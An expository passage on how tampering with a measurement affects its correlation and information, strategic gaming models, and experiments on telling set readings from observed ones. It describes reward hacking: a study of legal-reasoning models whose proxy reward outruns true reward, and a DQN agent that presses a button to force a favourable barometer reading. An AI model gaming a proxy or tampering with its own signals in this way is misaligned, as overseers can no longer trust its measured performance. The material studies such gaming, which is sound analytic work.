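At k = 0.5 the correlation is 0.55. At k = 1 the reading equals T + N, the target plus the thermometer's own error, so the correlation is 0. Above k = 1 the correlation is negative, because an agent who overcompensates makes the coldest rooms show the highest readings. At k = 2 it is −0.8.

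The correlation depends heavily on whether the agent responds to the temperature or to the reading. If the agent sees only the thermometer and adds a share of the gap between the target and the original reading, k(T − M), the new reading is (1 − k)M + kT. This is the blend again, and the correlation stays at 0.8 for every k below 1 because the signal and the noise shrink together. An agent who knows the true temperature can instead cancel the signal and leave the noise.

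At k = 1, the temperature still influences the reading by two routes, directly and through the agent, and the two effects cancel without anyone forcing the reading to a fixed value. Methods that infer causes from correlations usually assume that such cancellation doesn't occur. This assumption is called faithfulness, and Eberhardt and Scheines also adopt it. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence.

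Kennaway shows that direct causation with almost no correlation is routine in control systems, such as thermostats and cruise control, because they are built to cancel outside influences. In one simulation, a controller adjusts its output at a rate proportional to the gap between a target and the quantity it controls, while a randomly varying disturbance acts on the same quantity. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the disturbance had a correlation of 0.043 with the quantity it directly affected, too small to distinguish from zero. Its correlation with the controller's output, to which it had no direct link, was −0.999. Changing the parameters or collecting more data does not remove the pattern.

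If a small device heated or cooled a thermometer's bulb to hold the reading at 30, the reading would be almost useless for estimating the room's temperature. But the amount of heating or cooling would closely follow that temperature, so an auditor with a record of it could recover nearly all the lost information. If a forger typed in 30 instead, there would be no such record to use.

### Correlation, calibration and information

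Interference can affect calibration and mutual information as well as correlation. Calibration is whether the old rule still gives correct estimates. Mutual information is how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the temperature, on average, for someone who knows exactly what kind of interference took place. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For two jointly normal variables with correlation r, mutual information equals −½ log₂(1 − r²), or 0.74 bits for the undisturbed thermometer.

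| Interference | Correlation | Average error of the old rule, in degrees | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 degrees added to every reading | 0.80 | +3.2 | 100% |
| Every reading moved halfway to 30 | 0.80 | +3.2 | 100% |
| Independent shifts, average 0 and standard deviation 5 | 0.57 | 0 | 38% |
| Random 1% overwritten with 100 | 0.42 | +0.5 | 99% |
| Random 10% overwritten with 30 | 0.64 | +0.6 | 90% |
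| Random half overwritten with 30 | 0.33 | +3.2 | 50% |
| Random half overwritten with 20 | 0.57 | 0 | 50% |
| Random half overwritten with natural-looking values | 0.40 | 0 | 24% |
| Readings below 20 raised to 20 | 0.69 | +1.3 | 76% |
| Coldest tenth of rooms set to 30 | 0.19 | +1.1 | 135% |
| Half the gap between temperature and 30 added (k = 0.5) | 0.55 | +3.2 | 36% |
| The whole gap added (k = 1) | 0 | +6.4 | 0% |
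| Twice the gap added (k = 2) | −0.80 | +12.8 | 100% |

The old rule can be wrong for individual readings even when its average error is zero. If half the readings are replaced by natural-looking values, a reading of 30 is equally likely to be genuine or forged. The average temperature at that reading is therefore 23.2, halfway between 26.4 for genuine readings and 20 for forged ones. If the forgeries are all exactly 30, the rule fails only at that value.

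Of the two kinds of forgery, overwriting half the readings with 30 leaves the lower correlation (0.33 against 0.40) but about twice as much information, because we can recognise the forged readings. In a model where temperatures can take any decimal value, practically no genuine reading is exactly 30, so we can discard every 30 and trust the rest.

Information theorists call this arrangement an erasure channel. Each symbol either arrives intact or arrives as a visible blank. *Mutual Information Bounds via Adjacency Events* (2015) works through the standard example, in which blanks replace a share ε of the symbols and the information that remains is exactly 1 − ε of the original. The constant forgery works the same way, so the share kept is 1 − p. (With a display in whole degrees, about 1% of genuine readings would also show 30, and the share kept would be slightly smaller.)

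Less information survives when the forgeries look natural. If an informant told us which readings were fake, we could discard them and keep the share 1 − p, as before. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026) proves the lemma that revealing extra facts of this kind cannot reduce mutual information, so without the informant we keep at most 1 − p. Here we keep strictly less, because a fake reading of 23 looks just like a real one. With half the readings forged, numerical integration gives about 24% of the original information.

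In the row for the coldest tenth, tampering added information because the caretaker knew the true temperatures, and their choice of rooms reveals some of what they knew. To someone who knows the caretaker's habit, a reading of 30 places the room near 13 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 2.4 for an untampered reading. To everyone else, the same reading is badly misleading. The k = 2 row is similar, because someone who knows about the overcompensation can treat higher readings as signs of colder rooms and lose no information.

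So the amount of interference doesn't determine how much of the correlation is lost. Changing every reading can leave the correlation where it was, changing half of them can lower it by 0.11, and changing one in a hundred can lower it by 0.38. Eberhardt and Scheines reached a related conclusion about experiments. They found no general sense in which one intervention is "weaker" or "stronger" than another for learning about causes. The strategic models in the next section describe how far an agent will go given its incentives, but knowing how far it goes isn't enough to tell how much of the correlation survives.

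### Whether changes in the reading match changes in the goal

Analysts often check whether a surrogate metric used to train or evaluate an AI system correlates with the quantity they care about. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a talk at the 2026 ICML workshop *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, argues that this correlation leaves open what will happen as the system optimizes harder. It argues that the relevant question is whether improvements in the surrogate are matched by improvements in the target.

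The argument uses the Watt governor, a device for regulating steam engines. When the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, disputes the textbook description of the governor as a device that keeps the speed constant, because the engine settles at a slightly different speed for each workload. The governor instead matches the steam to the workload, since the speed stops changing only when the two balance.

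This matching depends on the speed being free to vary. If someone held it fixed from outside, the valve would no longer respond to the load. Weinberger makes the same point with a bathtub, where the outflow comes to equal the inflow from the tap because the water level adjusts. Keeping the level fixed with a second water supply breaks that equality. Likewise, a heating system that follows a thermometer can match its heat output to a room's heat loss only while the reading responds to the room's temperature.

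The thermometer example supports the talk's main claim. In two buildings, every thermometer reading has gone up by 5 degrees. One owner turned up the radiators, which made every room 5 degrees warmer, while the other taped heat sources to the thermometer bulbs. In both buildings, the correlation between readings and room temperatures is 0.80, and the readings are equally informative about which rooms are warmest. Only comparing the change in the readings with the change in room temperature reveals the difference, because each added degree on the thermometer corresponds to a degree of warmth in the first building and to none in the second. By this test, every kind of interference in the table is a failure, including those that leave the correlation at 0.80, because none of them warms a room.

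But that also makes matching a poor guide to how useful the readings still are. Someone choosing a warm room from many will do just as well if every reading shifts by 5 degrees. In both cases, the tenth of rooms with the highest readings have an average temperature of 25.6 degrees. With independent shifts of standard deviation 5, that average falls to 24.0, and with k = 1 it falls to 20, the same as for rooms picked at random. If temperatures and readings are normally distributed, the gain over a random pick is proportional to the correlation between them.

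Anyone who monitors a measurement over time may therefore want to check both whether it still correlates with the goal and whether it is rising faster than the goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in AI models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a moving window during training. It also tracks the regret gap, which is the gain in proxy reward since the start minus the gain in true reward. An early phase of training sets the conversion rate between the two rewards.

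For the thermometers, where the exchange rate is one degree for one degree, the regret gap would be 5 in the building with the taped heat sources and 0 in the one with the radiators. The correlation would dip while the window included readings from both before and after the change, then return to 0.80. Independent shifts that average zero lower the correlation to 0.57 but leave the regret gap at 0. The gap would also stay at 0 if someone invented half the readings, as long as those had the right average.

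## Strategic models: how much agents distort a measure and what can be recovered

Heating thermometer bulbs makes their readings less informative only if the amount of heating varies from room to room. Tampering takes money or effort, so how much people do depends on how much they gain from a higher reading. Economists model this as a two-step game in which an observer announces a rule for turning measurements into decisions, and the people subject to it then choose how much to distort their measurements.

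### When everyone distorts by the same amount

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a statistician fits a linear formula to clean historical data and publishes it. Future applicants gain from a higher predicted outcome, but distorting their figures reduces their payoff. The statistician also knows how much a given distortion reduces it.

To put this in terms of thermometers, suppose a city pays landlords one euro a day for each degree of estimated room temperature. It uses the old rule, 20 + 0.64 × (m − 20), which is the same as 7.2 + 0.64m. Heating a bulb by a degrees costs 0.064a² euros a day, so each extra degree costs more than the one before. The landlord's profit from tampering is

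0.64a − 0.064a²

The derivative, 0.64 − 0.128a, is zero at a = 5, so the landlord adds 5 degrees. For any slope β and any cost of the form (c/2)a², the first-order condition is β − ca = 0, which gives

a = β/c

The true temperature does not appear in this formula, so all landlords add 5 degrees, whether their rooms are warm or cold. Every estimate rises by β²/c, or 3.2 degrees. The city can cancel this by lowering the intercept of its rule from 7.2 to 4.0. The slope stays at 0.64, so landlords have the same incentive and still add 5 degrees. The new rule then gives the same estimates that the old one gave for honest readings.

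The landlords now get the same payments as if nobody had heated a thermometer, but each spends 1.60 euros a day on heating a bulb. A landlord who stopped alone would save 1.60 euros a day but lose 3.20, because the city would still subtract 3.2 degrees from everyone's estimate.

The statistician has no reason to care about this waste. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who did care would shrink the formula's coefficients further, because total spending on manipulation rises with the sum of the squared coefficients. Averaging several formulas also helps reduce this spending. If two formulas cause the same spending and have no figures in common, averaging them halves every coefficient and cuts the spending on each figure to a quarter, so total spending is half what either would cause alone.

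Lowering the intercept works when the cost depends on the absolute size of the distortion. In company accounts, the cost may depend instead on the percentage by which a firm inflates a figure. Suppose that adding a to a true figure x costs a²/(2x). Each firm then adds βx, so large firms add more than small ones, and the statistician has to lower the slope. If the slope in the clean data was 0.75, the right slope to publish is 0.5. Firms respond by inflating their figures by 50%, and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. (For some negative slopes, no such correction exists.)

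### When people differ in their ability to game

The city could undo the tampering because it knew exactly how much each landlord would add. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) drops that assumption and gives each person two hidden characteristics. The observer wants to know the natural action η (eta), which is what the measurement would be if nobody gamed it. Gaming ability γ (gamma) determines how strongly the person responds to an incentive. For a search engine, η might be a website's relevance to a query, and γ its owner's skill at raising the site's ranking without making it more relevant.

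The observer gives each site a score of βx + β₀, where x is the measurement. An owner who values the score and pays (x − η)²/(2mγ) for gaming will choose

x = η + mβγ

The constant m, which is the same for every owner, describes how easy the measurement is to manipulate. The landlords' formula a = β/c still applies, but each owner has a different cost, c = 1/(mγ), which the observer can't see. A high x may therefore come from a relevant site or from a skilled owner.

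The simplest case has m = 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated, with averages of 0 and variances of 1. (Setting the average of γ to 0 loses nothing, because the observer can correct for average gaming by lowering the intercept, as the city did.) The score's error is then

β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η

and its average square, the observer's loss, is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The correlation between x and η is 1/√(1 + β²), so it falls as the observer puts more weight on the measurement.

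A naive observer starts from old data in which nobody had a reason to game the measurement, so x equals η and the best weight appears to be 1. Once owners respond to that weight, the loss is 1, the same as if the observer had ignored the measurement and given every site the average score.

The observer might then collect new data and fit the rule again. When owners respond to a weight β, the best weight for the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.5 for β = 1. Owners game less under a weight of 0.5, so the best weight for the next round of data is 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The process settles at about 0.68, the only weight that is best for the data it produces.

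That self-consistent rule has a loss of 0.32. An observer who commits in advance to a weight of about 0.59 reduces the loss to 0.29. Following Frankel and Kartik, we can split each loss into two parts. The first is due to missing information and remains even if the observer makes the best linear use of x. The second is due to using x badly.

| Rule | Weight β | Correlation of x with η | Loss from missing information | Loss from using x badly | Total loss |
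|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the measurement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Self-consistent | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best with commitment | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Putting less weight on the measurement makes it more informative, because owners gain less from gaming it and differences in their skill at gaming add less noise. The observer then underuses the data, but the resulting loss is small near the self-consistent weight. Lowering the weight by 0.01 from there reduces the loss from missing information by about 0.006 and adds only about 0.0004 through underuse. The loss from underuse grows with the square of the departure, so lowering the weight below a certain point (here 0.59) no longer reduces the total loss.

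This remedy requires the observer to keep the weight at 0.59 even though, once owners have responded to it, 0.74 would be the best weight for the resulting data. If owners expect the observer to switch to 0.74, they will game more from the start. A dominant search engine might be able to keep the lower weight, but Frankel and Kartik expect competing banks or colleges to end up at the self-consistent weight, since one that underused credit or test scores would put itself at a disadvantage.

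In this example, commitment reduces the loss by only 9% compared with the self-consistent rule, and most of the improvement on the naive rule comes from accounting for gaming at all. Commitment can help much more when the worst candidates are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik consider this plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. As the correlation between η and γ approaches −1, in some cases the self-consistent rule is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

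The advice reverses if the observer cares enough about gaming ability itself. A college, for example, might value a student's skill at preparing for tests because it could help in later courses. With m = 1 and no correlation between the two characteristics, the best weight exceeds the self-consistent one when gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the observer wants to measure.

### What separates the two results

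Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician recovers everything, but Frankel and Kartik's observer does not, because the distortion in Frankel and Kartik's model varies among people in a way the observer can't see. If everyone in that model had the same gaming ability, x would reveal η exactly at any weight.

Variation that the observer can see does not do this damage. If some landlords had thermometers in thick casings that cost twice as much to heat, and the city knew which ones, it could subtract 2.5 degrees from their readings and 5 from the rest. The firms that inflate their accounts by a fixed percentage add different amounts, but each amount follows from the true figure, so the statistician can work backwards. Frankel and Kartik give another example from the economics of signalling. If the people the observer most wants to reward can also raise their measurement most easily, and people differ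 in no other way, gaming can leave everyone in the right order, so the observer can still identify the people to reward.

Frankel and Kartik also analyse the loss that can occur when a measurement has a maximum, as a test score does. Even if everyone is equally good at gaming, people who would otherwise have had different scores can all reach the maximum, and no correction will separate them.

### Shifting weight between features

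Most scores combine several measurements, and some are easier to game than others. Frankel and Kartik suggest that if the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to manipulate than how much of their credit limit they are using, a credit score should put relatively more weight on the history.

Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* models people who differ, on each feature, in both their natural level and their ability to game it. A scorer combines the features into one number, and a decision-maker then makes the best use of that score. The scorer shares the decision-maker's interests but can't control the decision. Shrinking every weight by the same proportion would achieve nothing, because the decision-maker could scale the score back up. Hennessy and Goodhart summarise Ball's solution as underweighting some features, which deters manipulation, and overweighting others, so that the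 score is still right on average.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a rule of this general kind on people with money at stake. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those that use such data to decide on small loans in Kenya, but it paid rewards instead of making loans.

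In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, so the researchers could record their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used these payments to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

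In the final weeks, the experiment tested complete rules. For example, a participant might be offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Some rules came from LASSO, a standard statistical method that keeps only the most useful features and doesn't account for gaming. The "strategy-robust" rules came from a procedure that calculates how people would respond to each candidate rule and picks the one that predicts best after they respond. The robust rule for income put nearly three quarters less weight on outgoing texts than the LASSO rule did, but only 13% less on outgoing calls, which cost more to manipulate.

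The researchers told some participants only what the app was trying to guess, and showed others the full formula along with a calculator for their earnings. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of the payments, in dollars, across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess:

| Rule | No incentive to game | Formula secret | Formula public | Formula public, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
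| Standard | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.64 | 7.78 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.13 | 4.02 |

Publishing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. A published robust formula had an error 9.3% above that of the secret standard formula, so the robust method avoided more than half of the increase in error. When both formulas were public, the robust formula's error was 11% lower than the standard formula's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

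Björkegren and colleagues also examined whether hidden differences in gaming ability matter in practice, by changing how much unexplained variation in that ability their model included. Without any, the model was no better at predicting which public rules would do badly than assuming that nobody would change their behaviour. They conclude that much of the robust method's benefit comes from allowing for this variation, as one would expect from Frankel and Kartik's theory. However, they had initially chosen the amount of variation partly so that the robust rules would differ noticeably from the standard ones. They also badly overestimated how much harm publishing the standard formulas would do, as the last column shows.

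The app predicted people's characteristics poorly, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence test scores. The experiment therefore supports using the robust method to choose between weak predictors, but provides less evidence about how much the method would help a lender with a strong one.

### When a cleaner metric attracts more gaming

Instead of putting less weight on a measurement, an observer could try to make it harder to game. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that this can increase gaming when evaluations set prices, such as wages or credit terms. Gaming increases when most of the variation in the measurement is gameable, because a partial fix then raises the market's trust in the measurement faster than it reduces the effect of gaming.

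Reducing the effect of gaming on a metric can increase the reward for gaming. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1 and that differences in gaming add a variance of 9. The market pays for estimated quality, so it gives the metric a weight of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and each unit of gaming earns 0.1. A reform then halves the effect of all gaming on the metric, which cuts the variance from gaming to 2.25. The metric's weight rises to 1/3.25, or about 0.31. Each unit of gaming now moves the metric half as far but earns about 0.15, roughly 50% more than before. The reform would have to remove more than eight ninths of gaming's effect to bring the reward below its original level.

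Gans and Kominers find that this never happens when evaluations assign a fixed number of places by rank, as with seats at a university. Trust in the metric doesn't affect the reward in that case, because somebody gets each seat however unreliable the ranking is. The incentive to game depends instead on how far a unit of gaming moves a candidate relative to the spread of the scores. In the example, the reform reduces that distance from 0.32 to 0.28 standard deviations, so gaming becomes less attractive.

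The increase in the price case also depends on the market giving the metric whatever weight the data support. If an observer could commit to keeping the weight at 0.1, as Frankel and Kartik recommend in a different setting, halving the effect of gaming would halve the reward for it.

### What the models assume about costs and foresight

In the models of Hennessy and Goodhart, Frankel and Kartik, and Björkegren and colleagues, the cost of a distortion rises smoothly from zero, so a small reward produces a small distortion and nearly everyone distorts at least a little. With a quadratic cost, the distortion grows in proportion to the reward. Björkegren and colleagues found roughly that pattern in Nairobi, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. The main results of these models concern linear rules, in which an extra point is worth the same to everyone. A pass mark gives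 the strongest incentive to people just below it and none to those sure to pass, so even people with identical costs will distort by different amounts.

The observer also has to know something about the costs of manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician knows them exactly, and Frankel and Kartik's observer knows how gaming ability varies across the population. In practice, someone has to estimate them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The respondents mostly thought manipulation would be easier than it was, and the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment.

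It helps to have data on behaviour from before anyone had a reason to game the rule, because later data may be distorted. In their online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues describe how to estimate natural behaviour and manipulation costs together when a rule is already in use, but the method still requires random changes to the rule and depends more heavily on the model being right.

Anticipating gaming matters because refitting a rule after each round of it may never produce a stable one. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three features, choosing the numbers so that manipulation could do great harm. Each new fit matched the previous round's data very well but failed when people responded to it. The weights swung back and forth, and after a thousand rounds the squared error was still above 1,000, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

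People judged by a rule also need foresight, because they have to know the rule and work out their best response to it. Participants in Nairobi could do this only when they saw the formula. When it was public, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded. When it was secret, participants knew that the app was judging them but not how. About 39% of the estimated changes then went in the rewarded direction, so most went the wrong way.

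## Experiments on whether learners tell a set reading from an observed one

A landlord who heats a thermometer's bulb to raise the reading knows that this doesn't warm the room, but a learner that has only seen readings and temperatures rise together may heat the bulb and take the high reading as evidence that the room is warm. Experimenters have tested whether computer programs, students and rats stop treating a reading as evidence once they know, or could know, that someone has set it.

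### The dog and the barometer

Ashton invented a problem about a dog in Scotland that wants to go for a walk. The dog earns 8 points for walking in sunshine without a coat and 4 for walking in rain with one, and loses 8 if it dresses for the wrong weather. High air pressure brings sunshine 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that shows the pressure correctly 90% of the time.

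At each step the dog can go out with the coat, go out without it, or wait, which costs 1 point. For the same cost it can press a button that makes the barometer read "high" at the next step, whatever the pressure is. The graph is

button → barometer ← pressure → weather

In the simpler version of the problem, the pressure is high or low at random at each step. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sunshine is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. After a forced high reading the chance is 50%, and going out without a coat earns nothing on average. When the barometer reads low, the best plan is to wait for a genuine high reading.

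Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, ten times each. A2C learns only from what happens under its current strategy. DQN stores past experience and learns from random samples of it, including experience from strategies it no longer uses. The table gives the results with the pressure hidden, and the last row is a calculation for comparison.

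| Learner | Pressure random at each step | Pressure tends to persist |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | Waited for a genuine high reading in all ten runs; 4.15 points | Waited only if the barometer was low but the weather was fine, in all ten runs; 3.58 points |
| DQN | Pressed the button in all ten runs; 2.05 points | Pressed the button in all ten runs; 0.87 points |
| Going out at once, with a coat if the reading is low | 3.48 points | 3.48 points |

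DQN would have done better if the barometer had had no button. When Ashton let it observe the pressure directly, it waited for high pressure in all ten runs and earned 5.39 points, so the button misled it only when it had to infer the pressure from the barometer.

In the second version, the pressure has a 75% chance of staying the same from one step to the next. A forced high reading is then evidence against sunshine, because the dog presses the button when the barometer is low, and low pressure tends to last. The chance of sunshine after a press is only 34%. The caretaker who heats the bulbs in the coldest rooms creates the same kind of reversed signal. Ashton reports that in two of the ten runs, DQN also used the current weather, and pressed the button unless both the barometer and the weather pointed to sunshine.

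Ashton hypothesizes that DQN's stored experience mixes genuine and forced readings. The memory records that the barometer read high and the dog went out without a coat, but not whether the dog had pressed the button first. Rewards that followed genuine high readings therefore raise the estimated value of all high readings, and pressing the button is a quick way to get one.

Rough arithmetic fits this hypothesis. If a share f of the remembered high readings were forced, going out without a coat on a high reading seems to earn 5.12 × (1 − f). At a low reading, pressing the button first then looks better than going out in the coat, which earns 1.84, as long as f is below about 44%. But a dog that presses at every low reading forces half of its high readings, so its recent experience alone would not make pressing look worthwhile. Older memories, from when it pressed less, could. Ashton didn't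 test the hypothesis separately, and the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

Neither algorithm could have learned to disregard a forced high reading. The dog observes the barometer reading and the weather but not its own last action, so when it decides about the coat, a forced high reading looks the same as a genuine one. A2C succeeded by learning not to press. Ashton accepts that adding past actions to the observation might solve the problem, and suggests trying a network with memory. He also argues that real problems have hidden variables whose effects can last longer than any history a designer includes.

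### What people infer from a level that someone has set

People can tell a set reading from an observed one if they know the causal graph, even when they have never seen anyone interfere. Waldmann and Hagmayer showed this in *Seeing Versus Doing* (2005), using made-up medical data about chimpanzees.

In the first experiment, 50 students in Göttingen read about five substances in the blood. Half learned that pixin raises histamine and, by a separate route, sonin. In this story, histamine is a measurement of pixin and has no effect on sonin. The other half read a nearly identical story in which histamine does raise sonin, through two intermediate substances. Everyone saw the same records of 20 chimpanzees, ten with high levels of all five substances and ten with normal levels.

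The students then imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have high sonin. In one question, a doctor examined the animals and found high histamine in all of them. In another, the doctor had given them an injection that raised their histamine. If histamine does not affect sonin, the injection gives no evidence about pixin, and the best estimate is the usual rate of 10 in 20.

A second experiment, with 48 students, used three substances and less regular data. This time the two stories were a common cause and a simple chain. The table shows average estimates, with the correct answers in brackets.

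| Story | High level observed | High level caused by injection |
|---|---|---|
| Five substances, histamine doesn't affect sonin | 17.4 (20) | 8.5 (10) |
| Five substances, histamine raises sonin | 17.4 (20) | 17.7 (20) |
| Three substances, common cause | 14.8 (16) | 9.0 (10) |
| Three substances, chain | 13.7 (16) | 14.0 (16) |

The students had seen no injections in the data, and in the five-substance records every animal with high histamine also had high sonin. A learner relying only on those associations would have given the same answer to both questions. Two more experiments varied how common the root cause was and how strongly it acted. The students' estimates changed too, so they weren't just guessing "half" whenever they read about an injection.

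The students were less consistent than the averages suggest. Their estimates of the effect of the histamine injection had a standard deviation of 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, so many students must have answered well away from 10. They also did worse when the doctor lowered a level. The correct answer in the common-cause stories was still 10, but the average estimates were 4.8 and 6.3. Some students said they thought lowering histamine below normal might also lower sonin below normal.

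Waldmann and Hagmayer gave their students the graph, with the arrows drawn in, so the results show that people can use a causal model to reason about interference, but not that they would have found the right model from the records. DQN had no graph, but it had thousands of chances to press the button and observe the result.

### Rats that make the tone themselves

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues adapted the question for rats, which can't read instructions. Over six days, the rats learned that a signal (a light for some, a clicking sound for others) came before a tone on some trials and before sugar water on others. They also heard a noise that always came together with sugar water. If the rats treated the signal as a common cause of the tone and the sugar water, hearing the tone should have made them expect sugar water.

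For the test, the experimenters put a lever in the chamber, and some rats produced the tone by pressing it. Each of these rats had a partner in the next chamber that heard the same tones at the same moments without causing them. The experimenters counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder. A rat that has just made the tone itself has no reason to think the signal occurred, so it should expect sugar less than its partner does.

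The rats behaved as predicted. According to the team's *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), they poked the feeder less during a tone they had made than during one they only heard (p < 0.05). Who produced the noise, which had accompanied sugar directly, made no difference. The interaction, meaning that producing the sound mattered for the tone but not for the noise, was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05). The analysis covers 23 of the 32 rats, because five had not learned the initial task well enough and data from four more were lost to equipment failures.

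Another experiment, with 40 rats, compared a common cause with a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the sugar. A rat that understands the chain should expect sugar even after producing the tone. During the tone, the two kinds of training did not differ in this way. The predicted interaction appeared only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, when sugar would arrive in the chain. Rats with common-cause training, however, should have expected sugar during the tone.

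#### Were the rats just busy with the lever?

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed the simpler explanation that a rat pressing a lever is less likely to have its nose in the feeder, whatever it expects to find there. They repeated both experiments, recorded lever pressing during the sounds, and found that feeder visits were low in the conditions where pressing was high.

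Blaisdell and colleagues anticipated this objection. Rats that produced the noise had no trouble visiting the feeder, and rats that made the tone pressed the lever about as often over the whole session as those that only heard it (21 presses against 19). But these totals do not show how much the rats pressed during the tone. A programming error lost all the lever data for the experiment with the chain.

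The rival account also has a gap. In *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, Dwyer and Burgess (2011) acknowledge that the 2009 experiments did not reproduce the interaction on which the claim of causal reasoning rests, because making the sound reduced feeder visits after the control training too. Competition between lever and feeder may explain that result, but nobody has directly tested whether it explains the original one. They also point out that the two accounts are compatible. Someone busy turning on a sprinkler can't also take in the washing, but may still understand that the wet windows aren't a sign of rain. Dwyer and Burgess prefer the simpler account because of Morgan's canon, a traditional rule in animal psychology that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain what it does.

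*The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference* reports that rats treated events that followed one another, but not events that occurred together, as a cue to causation. The difference between the groups also disappeared when the rats heard the sound without pressing a lever.

In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) measured behaviour in 2-second steps, starting before the tone, and found evidence against both explanations. The main finding held in their 20 rats, as those that produced the tone visited the feeder less while it played. But in the 10 seconds before the tone, the same rats had visited the feeder more than their partners. Neither a lower expectation of food nor interference from the lever explains behaviour that came before both the press and the tone. A simple delay could account for the later drop only if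 the lever held a rat up for 14 seconds, although the feeder was only about 5 centimetres away.

Bowers and Timberlake think that lever pressing is part of a feeding sequence, in which a hungry rat searches the feeder, grabs the lever as it would grab prey, and then searches again. Partner rats also touched their levers, which did nothing, and their feeder visits rose before each touch, fell around it and then recovered. No tone followed these touches, so the rats can't have been discounting one. This is good evidence that much of the drop would have happened anyway. But the experiment had no equivalent of the noise paired directly with sugar, so it doesn't explain why producing that noise made no difference in the 2006 experiment.

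Bowers and Timberlake also question whether the original prediction follows from the causal model. Two effects of a common cause provide information about each other only while the state of the cause is unknown. A rat that can see that the light is off knows that the cause is absent, so the tone shouldn't lead it to expect sugar, whoever produced the tone. In the chain experiment, though, the experimenters had removed the bulb, which arguably left the light's state unknown. In a related study, *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions*, the same two researchers tested whether rats learn something different about a sound that they produce themselves. They found an effect on general activity but not on the usual measures of goal-directed behaviour.

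Several laboratories have found that rats behave differently after making a tone themselves. The evidence that this happens because they stop treating the tone as a sign of food is much weaker than the corresponding evidence for people.

### When a model treats its own output as evidence

A program that learns by imitation can make the dog's mistake even when there is no instrument to tamper with. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box, so the expert's choice works like an error-free reading of that location. A model that learns from many such experts correctly predicts that the prize will be in whichever box the expert opens.

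Now let the model choose, without telling it where the prize is. It picks a box at random, since experts open each box half the time. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat an expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize. In symbols, with A for the choice of box:

P(prize in box 1 | A = 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(A = 1)) = ½

The second line is correct for a choice that the model made itself. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion, and they correct it by treating the model's own past actions as interventions and everything else as observations. The model then learns from what happens after it acts, but not from the fact that it took the action.

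Further evidence doesn't necessarily correct the delusion. In a simulation, an expert chose among five slot machines, picking the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A model that imitated this expert and treated its own choices as evidence got stuck on a bad machine in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine.

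Losing didn't help because the model counted its own choice as an expert's, and that outweighed the loss. An expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1), while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't (0.75 against 0.25). Each time the model plays a machine and loses, it therefore doubles the odds it gives that machine over any other. If it counted only the loss, those odds would fall to a third of what they were.

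Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to language models. People choose their words partly based on facts that a model can't see, so a sentence written by a person is evidence about those facts. A sentence the model generates isn't evidence about them, but it enters the context in the same form. In their invented example, a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that it's tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. Training a new model on such text would reinforce the error.

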